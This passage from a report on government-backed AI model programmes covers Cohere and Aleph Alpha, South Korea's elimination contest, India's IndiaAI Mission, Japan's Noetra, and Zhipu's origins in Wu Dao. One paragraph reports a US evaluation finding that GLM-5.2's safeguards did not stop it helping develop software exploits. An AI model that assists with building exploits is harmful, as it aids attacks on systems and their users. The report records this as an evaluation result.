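That promise does not make Cohere the government's only supplier. BMDS, the German digital ministry, has described a parallel partnership with France, Mistral and SAP as open to further European providers. It is still unclear whether a Toronto-led company with mostly Canadian-side shareholders can count as European under procurement rules.

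The companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September 2026. Cohere says in its announcement that the combined firm will use the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people, have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, and keep the Heidelberg office as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, who became Aleph Alpha's joint chief executive after Andrulis, will be chief operating officer. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that Weinbach, the other founder, will be chief research officer.

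Cohere (2026) also advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in its press release. Their value depends on who can enforce them. A headquarters and two senior posts give Germany some influence, but a future board could withdraw them unless a shareholder or a ministry had a legal right to object.

Regulators had not approved the deal when the companies signed it, and Riehl reported that it would likely close later in 2026. Its status was still unclear at the end of October. *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026), a dpa report in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung, already called Cohere a Canadian-German company but did not mention regulatory approval. It described the merger as, in practice, a takeover of Aleph Alpha.

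That report concerned a funding round in which Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion). According to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026), the Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion. The round values the company at C$35.7 billion including the new money, so the government's full investment would buy a little over 4 percent. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said Cohere would keep its headquarters in Canada, and the company will spend about $1.2 billion on computing there by 2030. Canada will therefore be a shareholder with a stated commitment from the company, while Germany's influence comes mainly from its purchasing.

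Model training is likely to continue under the new owner. Cohere develops its own language models, called Command, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told dpa that the company intends to compete at the technological frontier. But if the deal closes, two independent developers will become one. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) notes that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

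### Costs or management

Andrulis gave an economic explanation for leaving the race. A developer pays for training before it earns anything, and has to recover the money while customers still want the model. In its 2024 report on the change of strategy, The Decoder wrote that a model costing millions of dollars could become outdated within weeks or even days of its release. Competition also pushed down prices for users, while development costs stayed high.

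Owning a model does little to protect a supplier from this when its customers are public offices. They buy a tool that can search their files and draft their letters, along with security, installation and support, and the model is a replaceable part of that tool. Baden-Württemberg could use Mistral's model for some tasks and keep Aleph Alpha as its supplier, and Aleph Alpha earned money from the system either way. A start-up in that position has good reason to spend its money on the tool and get its models from whoever makes the best ones.

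Meanwhile, each new model costs more to train. Frontier compute grows about fivefold a year, while Aleph Alpha forecast that its revenue would grow about 3.5-fold a year, from €5.9 million to €20 million and then €70 million. Spending can rise more slowly than compute because chips get cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic. Even so, if Aleph Alpha had met every target, its revenue would at best have kept pace with the cost of keeping its position relative to the frontier. The €70 million forecast for 2025 was also less than the nearly €100 million that a near-frontier run would cost, and the company had around 200 employees to pay.

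People close to the company gave Bergen a different explanation. They said it made decisions too slowly and coped badly with the role of national champion. Around the time of the 2023 funding round, its leaders argued about whether to launch a chatbot and whether to expand abroad. They turned down a financing offer from the American chip maker Intel in favour of mainly domestic investors. Andrulis concentrated on selling to German companies and agencies, although some colleagues wanted to look beyond Germany. German newspapers later reported missed sales targets, late products, unhappy customers and senior departures.

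Thomas Odenwald, who spent four months as a vice president at Aleph Alpha, partly blamed its customers, saying German businesses seldom take risks or decide quickly. Andrulis accepted some of the criticism. He said that, as a founder, he naturally thought the company should move faster, but that its plans for making money were more developed than its competitors'. He declined to discuss Intel's offer and said he had preferred investors who did not require the company to buy computing from them.

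Some strong evidence supports the management explanation. Aleph Alpha had a working product before ChatGPT existed, yet in 2023, the year of greatest public interest in AI, it sold less than a fifth of what it had forecast. Rising training costs cannot explain that shortfall. Mistral, also European, faced the same costs and started later, but kept releasing new models. Like other leading start-ups, it took money and computing power from American technology companies, the kind of help Aleph Alpha refused when it turned down Intel.

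Cost is a better explanation than slow German decision-making for why Aleph Alpha never went back to developing large models. Several well-funded American start-ups also abandoned their plans for large models at about the same time, after their founders left for Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The managers who took over Aleph Alpha in 2025 did not resume large-model development either. They sold the company to a larger one and released a small, efficient model.

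Both explanations are probably partly right. With €110 million in equity and €20 million in yearly sales, no management could have paid for a series of near-frontier models. Better management might have raised more equity and found more customers, as Mistral did, and the company could then have chosen whether to keep training its own models. The evidence for the management explanation is thin, since it comes mostly from unnamed insiders and one comparison with a rival, and a different founder might have failed in the same way.

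### Poro and Viking

In July 2024 the American chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy Silo AI, Finland's best-known model developer, for about $665 million in cash, and it completed the purchase that August. Silo AI, a private company in Helsinki, had built the Poro and Viking models with researchers at the University of Turku. Poro, with 34 billion parameters, was mainly for Finnish and English, and Viking covered the Nordic languages. The partners trained both on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland that runs on AMD chips.

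Few teams had trained large language models on AMD's chips, because most developers use Nvidia's. That experience was probably part of what AMD was paying for, and the team had gained much of it with publicly funded computing time. Unlike a government, a chip maker wants software and examples that persuade developers to buy its hardware, and a Finnish model serves that purpose only indirectly.

The team kept releasing models but no longer pretrained them from scratch. Its next Finnish model, Poro 2, started from the parameters of Meta's Llama. The European Open Source AI Index lists its developers as AMD Silo AI, the Turku researchers and a European data project. The index also credits AMD with Instella, a 3-billion-parameter model that does not start from another company's base, so AMD does pretrain models, though small ones and not for Finland in particular. Silo AI is also a partner in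 OpenEuroLLM.

### Unbabel and EuroLLM

Unbabel, a translation company in Lisbon, was the main commercial partner in EuroLLM. TransPerfect, a much larger translation company in New York, bought it in August 2025. The consortium released its 22-billion-parameter model that December, so the sale did not stop the training.

The universities in the consortium employed many of the researchers, and the European Union supplied the computing time, so the partners could continue regardless of what TransPerfect decided. Unbabel also had little reason to pretrain its own models. A translation service needs good results in a limited set of languages and can get them by adapting an existing model, so Unbabel had built its commercial Tower models on Llama and other companies' models. EuroLLM's loss of a route to paying customers was a larger effect of the sale than Europe's loss of an independent developer.

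Aleph Alpha had no such partners. It employed the researchers, held the computing contracts and owned the models itself, so whoever controlled the company could decide whether to keep training models.

### ALLaM and Humain

The Saudi government's Data and AI Authority developed ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English language models. It pretrained one 7-billion-parameter version from scratch and built others on Llama 2. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and ALLaM became part of its business.

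Humain put a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM into a public chatbot, Humain Chat, in August 2025. The launch came within three months of Humain taking over the model, which is hardly enough time to collect the data, pretrain a model of that size and test it, so the authority had probably done most of the training before the transfer. The chatbot is therefore better evidence that Humain can sell a model than that it pretrains new ones.

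Language models are also a small part of Humain's business. It plans to build data centres and sell computing on a large scale. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, which will also offer its Grok models in the kingdom. A company that earns money from hosting foreign models can keep an Arabic model for prestige or for government customers, but it has less need to make that model competitive. But Humain has far more money and many more chips than the authority had, so if its owner wanted, it could resume pretraining at a larger scale than any other project in this section.

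### Britain's taskforce

Britain changed its mind about building a national model before it had trained one. Early in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, some British experts called for a publicly funded model, which the press named BritGPT. In April the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Its aims included building the country's own capability in large models and encouraging their safe use across the economy.

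The taskforce's work soon narrowed to safety. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay warning about the race to build ever more powerful AI, became its chair in June. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November, at the Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test models trained by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes before release, and study how those models could help with cyberattacks or making weapons.

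In 2023, £100 million would have paid for perhaps one large training run, with little left for a successor. Testing is a more lasting use of the money, because a model loses its value when a better one appears, while a testing institute can apply the same skills and software to each new model and always has more to do. The institute does depend on other developers to build the models and to grant access for tests before release.

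Britain has since returned to the idea of national capability, but mainly through computing and investment in companies. It paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in 2025, and it plans a large expansion of public computing for research by 2030. A Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million, is meant to support British AI companies and research.

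Isambard-AI could train a sizeable national model. If each of its chips ran for three months at 300 trillion operations a second, the best rate SK Telecom reached, together they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Switzerland's Apertus. But many research groups share the machine. One of them, the UK-LLM project led by University College London, used it to produce a Welsh-language model by adapting one that Nvidia had already trained.

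## Governments that subsidise several companies at once

German politicians put their hopes in one company, Aleph Alpha, which stopped competing with the leading laboratories in 2024. A government can reduce the risk of relying on one company by funding several to train models and comparing the results. South Korea runs a contest that eliminates teams about every six months. India and Japan have also shared public computing among many developers, but without elimination rounds.

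### How South Korea's contest works

The South Korean government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. The government wanted a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign laboratory, with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. According to the ZDNet Korea report *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the comparison is with the newest models of the previous six months, so the target rises as those models improve.

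Fifteen consortia applied to the Korean government's programme. Ten passed a review of their documents, and in August 2025 the government chose five (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, SemiAnalysis). Their lead companies were Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's best-known search engine; LG AI Research; SK Telecom; NC AI, which grew out of a games company; and the start-up Upstage. The government planned to cut the field to four, then three, then pick two winners at the end of 2026 and support them through 2027.

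The teams get help with computing, data and researchers. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, most of which went to Korean companies for books, news articles and video broadcasts that all the teams could use. Each team also received about $2 million to buy its own data. The government also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million.

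Each round is scored out of 100 points, with 40 for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for user testing. In the first round, tests from the National Information Society Agency, a public body, were worth 10 of the 40 benchmark points and covered mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. Thirteen widely used international tests were worth 20, and the other 10 depended on how each model did against a target model its team had chosen. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Forty-nine users, including founders of AI start-ups, tried websites that ran on the models and judged their usefulness and cost.

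### The Naver ruling

LG won the first round of South Korea's national AI foundation model competition in January 2026 with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. SK Telecom's A.X K1 tied with LG for the best score on the public agency's tests. NC AI came last and was eliminated, so the other four teams expected to advance, but the science ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud.

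Naver's model could process images and sound as well as text. It did this with encoders, separate neural networks that turn a picture or a recording into numbers a language model can use. Naver took its encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models and kept their weights (parameters) frozen, meaning it did not train them further. It disclosed this in its technical report.

The ministry required each team to start from newly initialised weights and do the training itself. In a question-and-answer session translated by the Korean games site Inven in *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (Inven Global, 2026), officials said that developers commonly use outside encoders and that the ministry objected only to the frozen weights. They did not want teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Naver had not asked in advance whether it could use the encoders. It later explained that it had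 its own and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system, but by then the judges had finished. Kan and colleagues are more sympathetic to Naver, writing that the government had been unclear about what teams could borrow and decided only after the teams had submitted their models.

Upstage and SK Telecom also faced complaints about borrowing from other models. The experts concluded that both had trained their own weights and had only been careless about crediting their references.

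Training from scratch is defined here in terms of the language model itself, so Naver remained an independent developer. The ruling did little for Korea's control over the technology, because the encoders were free of licence restrictions and Alibaba could not have withdrawn the copies Naver already had. The ministry was protecting the experience of training every part, which is valuable if the aim is to build up skills but has little effect on how well the finished model works.

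Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete again. That left three teams instead of the planned four, so the ministry invited any capable company to apply for the empty place, including the consortia that had missed out the first time. It promised the newcomer the same total development time, chips and data as the others. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, won the place. Critics complained that the government had changed the rules halfway through.

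### The team with the best benchmark score goes out

All four teams published new models in July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines independent tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding into one score, Motif 3 scored 47. Upstage's Solar Open2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports the ministry's statement that Motif 3 ranked tenth worldwide and first among models from outside the United States and China. Motif 3's score would meet the 95 percent target only if the world's best model scored below 50.

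Motif had raised just $17 million, and Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices. They report that Motif had access to 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The ministry gives the same number for the state's chip support in the first half of 2026, so each team probably received 768, and most or all of Motif's computing probably came from the contest.

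On 18 August the ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would go on to the third round and Motif would not. It published the averages and the gaps between the best and worst teams, but not individual scores. The January benchmark average in the table was calculated by subtracting the other two averages from the total.

| Category | Points available | Average, January (5 teams) | Average, August (4 teams) | Gap between best and worst, August |
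|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 30.4 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert review | 35 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User testing | 25 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

A category's effect on the ranking depends on both how many points it carries and how far apart the teams score. Benchmarks carried the most points, but the best team scored only 4 points more than the worst. In the other two categories, a team could fall up to 7.4 points behind a rival. Kan and colleagues say that Motif came first in benchmarks and last in both of the others, which would explain why it lost overall.

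Motif filed a formal objection questioning the scoring formula, which had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about 4 points (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Multiplying each index score by 25/100 gives Motif 11.75 points and LG 7.75, which matches Motif's complaint. If the ministry had instead given the best entrant all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, LG would have got about 16.5, and Motif would have led by about 8.5. LG could not have made up that much outside the benchmarks, so Motif would have finished ahead if the two did about equally well on the remaining benchmarks.

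The ministry defended its choices by saying that the contest was meant to produce models that people use, and that it had agreed the criteria with the companies beforehand. It had raised the weight of usability within the expert review from 10 points to 15. Officials also argued that a composite index can change considerably depending on which tests it includes, and that the public agency's tests covered Korean language, safety and reliability better. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said that the agency responsible for the assessment had found no sign that Motif had trained its model to memorise the tests, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026).

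More than 1,400 people applied to be user testers, and 185 took part. Ryu said that the testers' scores were not decisive, although the gap between teams was widest in those scores. Testers knew which company's model they were using, and Kan and colleagues suspect that this helped the better-known companies. They criticise the expert grading more strongly. Experts graded headings such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", and large companies can promise customers and partners more easily than a start-up can. Kan and colleagues also heard that some experts feared Motif's technology might go abroad through foreign investors. Kan and colleagues find this concern odd because the contest requires teams to publish their technology.

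The ministry had a reasonable argument that a national model should have users. SK Telecom already ran its model in large commercial services, and Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and worked with the Korean chip company FuriosaAI. But judging firms on their existing customers makes the contest less useful for discovering good but little-known developers such as Motif.

Motif said it wanted to see the detailed scores and criteria and to learn whether the user tests had been blind, not to overturn the result. The ministry promised a final decision within 15 days. The elimination stood, and in December the remaining companies were still LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to 김 (2026) in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, a ZDNet Korea comparison of national AI programmes.

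### The government has second thoughts

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, conceded in late August that the government had to ask whether its evaluation system still made sense when AI was changing every three to six months. In September Korean media reported that the ministry was considering dropping the final round and setting up a special purpose company, a firm created for one project, to build a frontier model. Nam (2026) describes the confusion in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Bae replied on Facebook that the contest would continue and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. He argued that many industries need a model that suits their budget, speed and security requirements more than they need a huge one. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, did not accept that the advance of American and Chinese AI had taken the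 government by surprise, and blamed a lack of strategy.

On 2 October Ryu set out a plan with two tracks, the contest and a frontier AI programme. The contest's third round runs until the end of January 2027, and in mid-February the ministry will choose two finalists and support them until the end of that year. The ministry has raised the chip support from 768 to about 1,000 B200s. The government will spend 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, on the frontier AI programme, which is due to begin in March 2027.

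The contest lends chips and data, while the new frontier programme would buy shares in developers and require private investors to put in a similar amount. Including the private money, the frontier programme's budget would be about 20 times the contest's. The state's share is to come from a new fund, whose legal basis was still a draft in October. The government planned to invite applications as soon as the National Assembly approved the 2027 budget in December, and to choose the recipients in February at the earliest.

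Ryu said that matching the American companies was unrealistic, but that about 5 trillion won of public money and a similar private sum might bring Korea close to the best Chinese open models. An Electronic Times report, *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026), gives a more ambitious aim, beating the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Either goal fits poorly with Bae's case for the programme, which pointed to cyber threats and the power of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because a model level with the Chinese open ones would be weaker than Mythos.

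Experts doubted that Korea's sovereign model contest and its frontier programme could coexist. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicts that companies and public bodies would prefer a Korean frontier model if one appeared, leaving little reason to continue the contest. He thinks concentrating resources on the frontier programme could be more effective. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He also suggests upgrading the existing models and avoiding paying twice for the same datasets.

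The timetable is also awkward, because companies would have to decide whether to apply for the frontier programme before they know who has won the contest. One of the contest's expert judges told ZDNet Korea that this was bound to confuse companies. The finalists will not join the frontier programme automatically. The ministry is considering giving them priority, but Ryu does not want concern for the finalists to distort how the government divides its resources.

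People outside the AI industry raise a simpler objection, that Korea could use American or Chinese models instead. *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유* (이, 2026), a column by an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defends both tracks but concedes that this objection is strong. ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users in Korea in April, American models perform better, and Chinese open-weight models cost less.

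In November, Upstage's Solar Pro 4, a commercial model separate from its contest entry, went into service on an AI platform that two ministries run for central and local government. Offices can use it on the government's internal network without buying chips, according to 조 (2026), in *업스테이지 '솔라 프로 4' 범정부 AI 공통기반 탑재…행정망 국산 AI 활용*. Edaily's *내년 독파모 3차 모델 나오면 국방에 즉시 적용해야* (2026) reports a proposal to adapt the third-round models for military work as soon as they appear in 2027.

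### India takes shares in its developers

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.1 billion. The money covers models, chips, data and training for specialists. A call for model proposals opened in January 2025 and drew 506 applications. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 projects, according to 김. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) reports that 12 organisations were selected to build foundation models. The difference may partly come from counting projects instead of organisations. By June 2026 the mission's shared pool had more than 45,000 chips.

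Soket AI, a Bengaluru start-up with about 20 employees, shows how the support works. Founded in 2019, it turned to building its own models after ChatGPT appeared, but had trouble raising money because investors preferred applications that use existing models. In December 2026 it announced a $27 million funding round, of which the state provided $21 million. Only $1.6 million of the state's share is cash, with $17.6 million in computing time and $1.8 million in data storage. The state will convert 60 percent of its contribution into shares, and the other 40 percent is a grant.

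The computing time is 1,536 H100 chips for a year, or about 13.5 million chip-hours, which works out to $1.31 per chip-hour. Soket trained its first model, the 26-billion-parameter EKA-1, from scratch. The final training run cost $2 million to $3 million. At the same hourly price, that would have bought 1.5 million to 2.3 million chip-hours, a little less than SK Telecom used for A.X K1. Soket spent $10 million to $12 million on research and development in all, three to six times the cost of the final run.

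The IndiaAI Mission presented EKA-1 on 3 November, and Soket published its weights on 1 December. The model covers India's 22 official languages and about 20 more from developing countries, such as Burmese and Sinhala. Soket hopes to sell it to defence, finance and cybersecurity customers that worry about foreign models. The company has promised a model with 120 billion parameters in the first quarter of 2027. Later that year it wants to build one with more than a trillion, but it still has to find the money. Even if Soket used its whole year of chip time for one training run and matched SK Telecom's average speed, it would reach only about 2% of Grok 4's training compute.

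At the November launch, the IndiaAI Mission presented EKA-1 and a second model from ZenteiQ, another start-up with state support (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026). Both models can run offline for secure work in coding, mathematics and science, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026).

Sarvam AI, the best funded of the mission's developers, has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The government plans to take 1 to 2 percent of the company in return for subsidised computing, as part of a $300 million funding round that values Sarvam at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, close to what the state put into Soket. Sarvam could probably continue without the government's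 help, whereas Soket might not have started without it. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is still developing models for India's many languages.

This arrangement gives the government a share in any success and lets weaker projects fade without being publicly judged. But the government has no set time to compare the models and move chips from weak teams to strong ones. Split evenly among 20 projects, the pool of 45,000 chips would give each about 2,250, more than a Korean finalist gets. The pool also serves other users, though, and the projects differ greatly in size.

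### Japan pools its developers

Japan's economy ministry and its technology development agency, NEDO, started GENIAC in February 2024 to help the country's generative AI developers with computing. In June 2026 the programme chose 16 new projects, which makes it the broadest scheme here after India's. It supports developers in successive rounds without narrowing them down to a winner.

A month later Japan also backed a single company. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda launched Noetra, which has 44 investors, to build one large model for robots and factories. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that the government will provide up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years. The government has set aside 387.3 billion yen for the financial year to March 2027, and the rest depends on Noetra's progress.

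Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, said the company aimed to bring together Japan's scattered AI research, according to yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the launch. Engineers are seconded from the core members, from a national research institute and from the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, another developer, are also investors.

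NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) sets out the schedule. Noetra will begin on rented Japanese computers and aims to start building a reasoning model in the current financial year. It is due to start building a data centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips in April 2027. The centre should open in June 2028, more than a year after work on the reasoning model is due to start. Noetra plans a model that handles text, images, video and sound by the 2028 financial year, and one that understands the physical world by 2030.

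Pooling may leave Japan with fewer independent developers. NEC, which says it can build models entirely from scratch, plans to develop specialised models on top of Noetra's. If the other investors do the same, one larger developer could replace several small ones. None of the investors has said it will stop pretraining its own models, and GENIAC still supports separate projects.

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Models so far | Position in late 2026 |
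|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, contest | About $350 million | About 1,000 B200s, probably per team | Two generations from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, one from Motif | Three teams left, two from February |
| Korea, frontier programme | $3.5 billion, plus private match | Not settled | None | Applications due after the budget vote |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | $1.1 billion for all its work | More than 45,000 in a shared pool | Sarvam's two, EKA-1 and ZenteiQ's | 20 projects, several still in development |
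| Japan, GENIAC | Computing support | Varies by project | Varies by project | 16 new projects in June |
| Japan, Noetra | Up to $6.2 billion | 27,500 Rubin chips from 2028 | None | Early development |

### Does a contest keep more developers going?

The best argument for the contest is that governments are bad at picking winners early. In January, LG had the highest total score and a perfect user score, so a government choosing one company then would have chosen LG. Seven months later, LG's new model had the lowest index score of the four, and the highest belonged to a company that had not been in the first round. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said progress was slow because LG had deliberately made its model much larger, which he called a necessary step towards competing with the frontier (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). LG's approach may still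 prove right, but the government does not have to rely on it because it supports several teams.

Funding several teams also lets a government compare several designs. *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) compared the technical documents of the four August entries and found that they differed in size, training method and architecture. Motif's and Upstage's models were less than half the size of the conglomerates' but scored higher on the index. The government learned this in one round, at a cost per team that a single large project could hardly match. If $15 million buys the computing for a model like Motif 3, the contest's whole budget could cover the computing for more than 20 such models.

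It is less clear whether the contest created new developers. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT, and they have their own money and reasons to continue. Naver left the contest in January and is planning a data centre that will draw a gigawatt of power, far more than any team in the contest could use. State help probably affected how quickly and ambitiously these companies built models more than whether they built them. The help made more difference to Upstage and Motif, which had less computing power of their own.

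A knockout contest also ends support at an arbitrary time for companies that depend on it. Kan and colleagues warn that Motif may have to leave Korea to find money and chips. So far it has stayed, and according to a 2 December headline on 김's page at ZDNet Korea, its chief executive had received an industrial medal and intended to build a model to replace Chinese ones. Under the contest's rules, two of the six teams that took part will still be subsidised in February. The contest therefore supports more developers than backing a single champion would, but only while the rounds last.

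The critics are right that each team has too few chips to get near the frontier. About 1,000 chips running for six months provide 4.4 million chip-hours. At the rate per chip that Germany's Soofi S achieved, a single training run using all of them would perform 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.8 percent of Grok 4's training compute. But pooling the chips would not solve the problem. One team with all three allotments would reach 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of the near-frontier cutoff, and would have no chip time left for experiments.

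The shortage comes mainly from the size of the budget, and dividing it among teams makes it only somewhat worse. A tenth of the frontier's compute in December 2026 is estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same rate per chip and €4 an hour, a run that size would cost about €300 million to €1 billion. Korea's frontier programme could afford that for one team, and perhaps for two with private money, although the cutoff is likely to be several times higher by the time they finish. If the 4.7 trillion won were divided among five teams, as the contest first did, none of them could afford a near-frontier model.

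## Public programmes that led to strong independent companies

South Korea, India and Japan lend chips to companies that already train models. Beijing began with a public research institute, which presented a very large model in 2021. The scientist who led that work had also helped found a start-up, Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad and now makes some of the world's strongest open-weight models. France's Mistral also became a strong developer, but it did not grow out of a single public project.

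### What Wu Dao was

In March 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the city government finances, presented Wu Dao, more a group of projects than a single model. Jie Tang, a computer science professor at Tsinghua University and the academy's academic vice-director, led more than 100 researchers from three universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Tsinghua University. One project, Wen Yuan, built Chinese language models. Another matched pictures to text, using 650 million pairs, and a third predicted protein structures. The best known, Wen Hui, generated poems and images, and its researchers produced two tools that mattered later.

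One of these tools was GLM, short for General Language Model. At the time, the two main kinds of language model were represented by Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT. BERT guessed missing words from the text on both sides, which made it good at classifying sentences but not at writing. GPT models could write, because they predicted the next word, but they used only the text before it. GLM models are trained in both skills by filling gaps. The developers remove whole stretches of a text, and the model reads everything around each gap and fills it in one word at a time.

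The other tool, FastMoE, was software for training mixture-of-experts models, and it ran 47 times faster than a simple version. It made it possible to train Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Only some of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model are active for each token, so Wu Dao 2.0 may not have needed ten times as much computing as GPT-3, or even any more.

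### From the academy to Zhipu

Zhipu is older than Wu Dao. Tang and several colleagues founded it in June 2019, building on the research of a Tsinghua group that had run AMiner, a database of scientists, since 2006. Zhipu's first products were knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, things and ideas. The company turned to pretraining at about the time of Wu Dao and released a 10-billion-parameter GLM in 2021.

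GLM-130B followed in August 2022, a month after BLOOM. It has 130 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little less than BLOOM. Tsinghua researchers did much of the work, but by then, a year after Wu Dao, the start-up Zhipu was paying for the computing.

The academy also seems to have earned a financial return. In Zhipu's first funding round, a company called Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan paid for its shares with intellectual property worth about 20 million yuan. Zhiyuan is the academy's Chinese name, so the company was presumably its commercial arm. In August 2025 the company sold a little under a third of its original stake for 80 million yuan.

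Other people from Wu Dao started or joined different companies. Yang Zhilin, a co-author of the original GLM paper, runs Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Zhiyuan Liu, a Tsinghua professor who worked on Wen Yuan's CPM models, co-founded ModelBest, whose small MiniCPM models keep the CPM name. The university and the companies have kept their ties. In January 2026 Tsinghua and Zhipu held a conference in Beijing where Tang and Yang both spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

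BAAI kept working on language models at first, and in 2023 it released Aquila, a family of open models. By 2025 it had shifted its main effort to models that combine text, images and video, and to robots and brain data. It named the new series Wujie instead of Wu Dao. Under this report's definitions, Wu Dao *continued from scratch* because Tang's team pretrained its successors at Zhipu, though BAAI, which the city funded, no longer leads that work.

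### Z.ai's models

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at cyberattack tasks at the time of testing. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, but that it appeared harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

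GLM-5.3 followed in August as an update aimed at coding, long tasks and cybersecurity, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October it was the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The index covers only that field, so the result does not show that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model overall.

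Z.ai also has a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *AI丨智譜發布輕量級旗艦模型 對標DeepSeek* that Flash scored higher overall than GLM-5.2 and costs a tenth as much to use as GLM-5.3. The company serves Flash on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. It has good reason to avoid American chips, because in January 2025 the US government put it on a trade blacklist that restricts its purchases of American technology.

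Flash cannot be a near-frontier model in the sense used here. With 18 billion active parameters, it takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP to train on each token. Reaching a tenth of Grok 4's compute would take about 460 trillion tokens, 17 times as many as Germany's Soofi S was trained on. The full GLM-5.3 presumably took more compute than Flash, but its test scores are weak evidence of how much.

### Who paid for Zhipu

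Before its stock-market listing, Zhipu disclosed that it had raised 8.4 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from investors. The table shows how much of this came from funds that local governments control.

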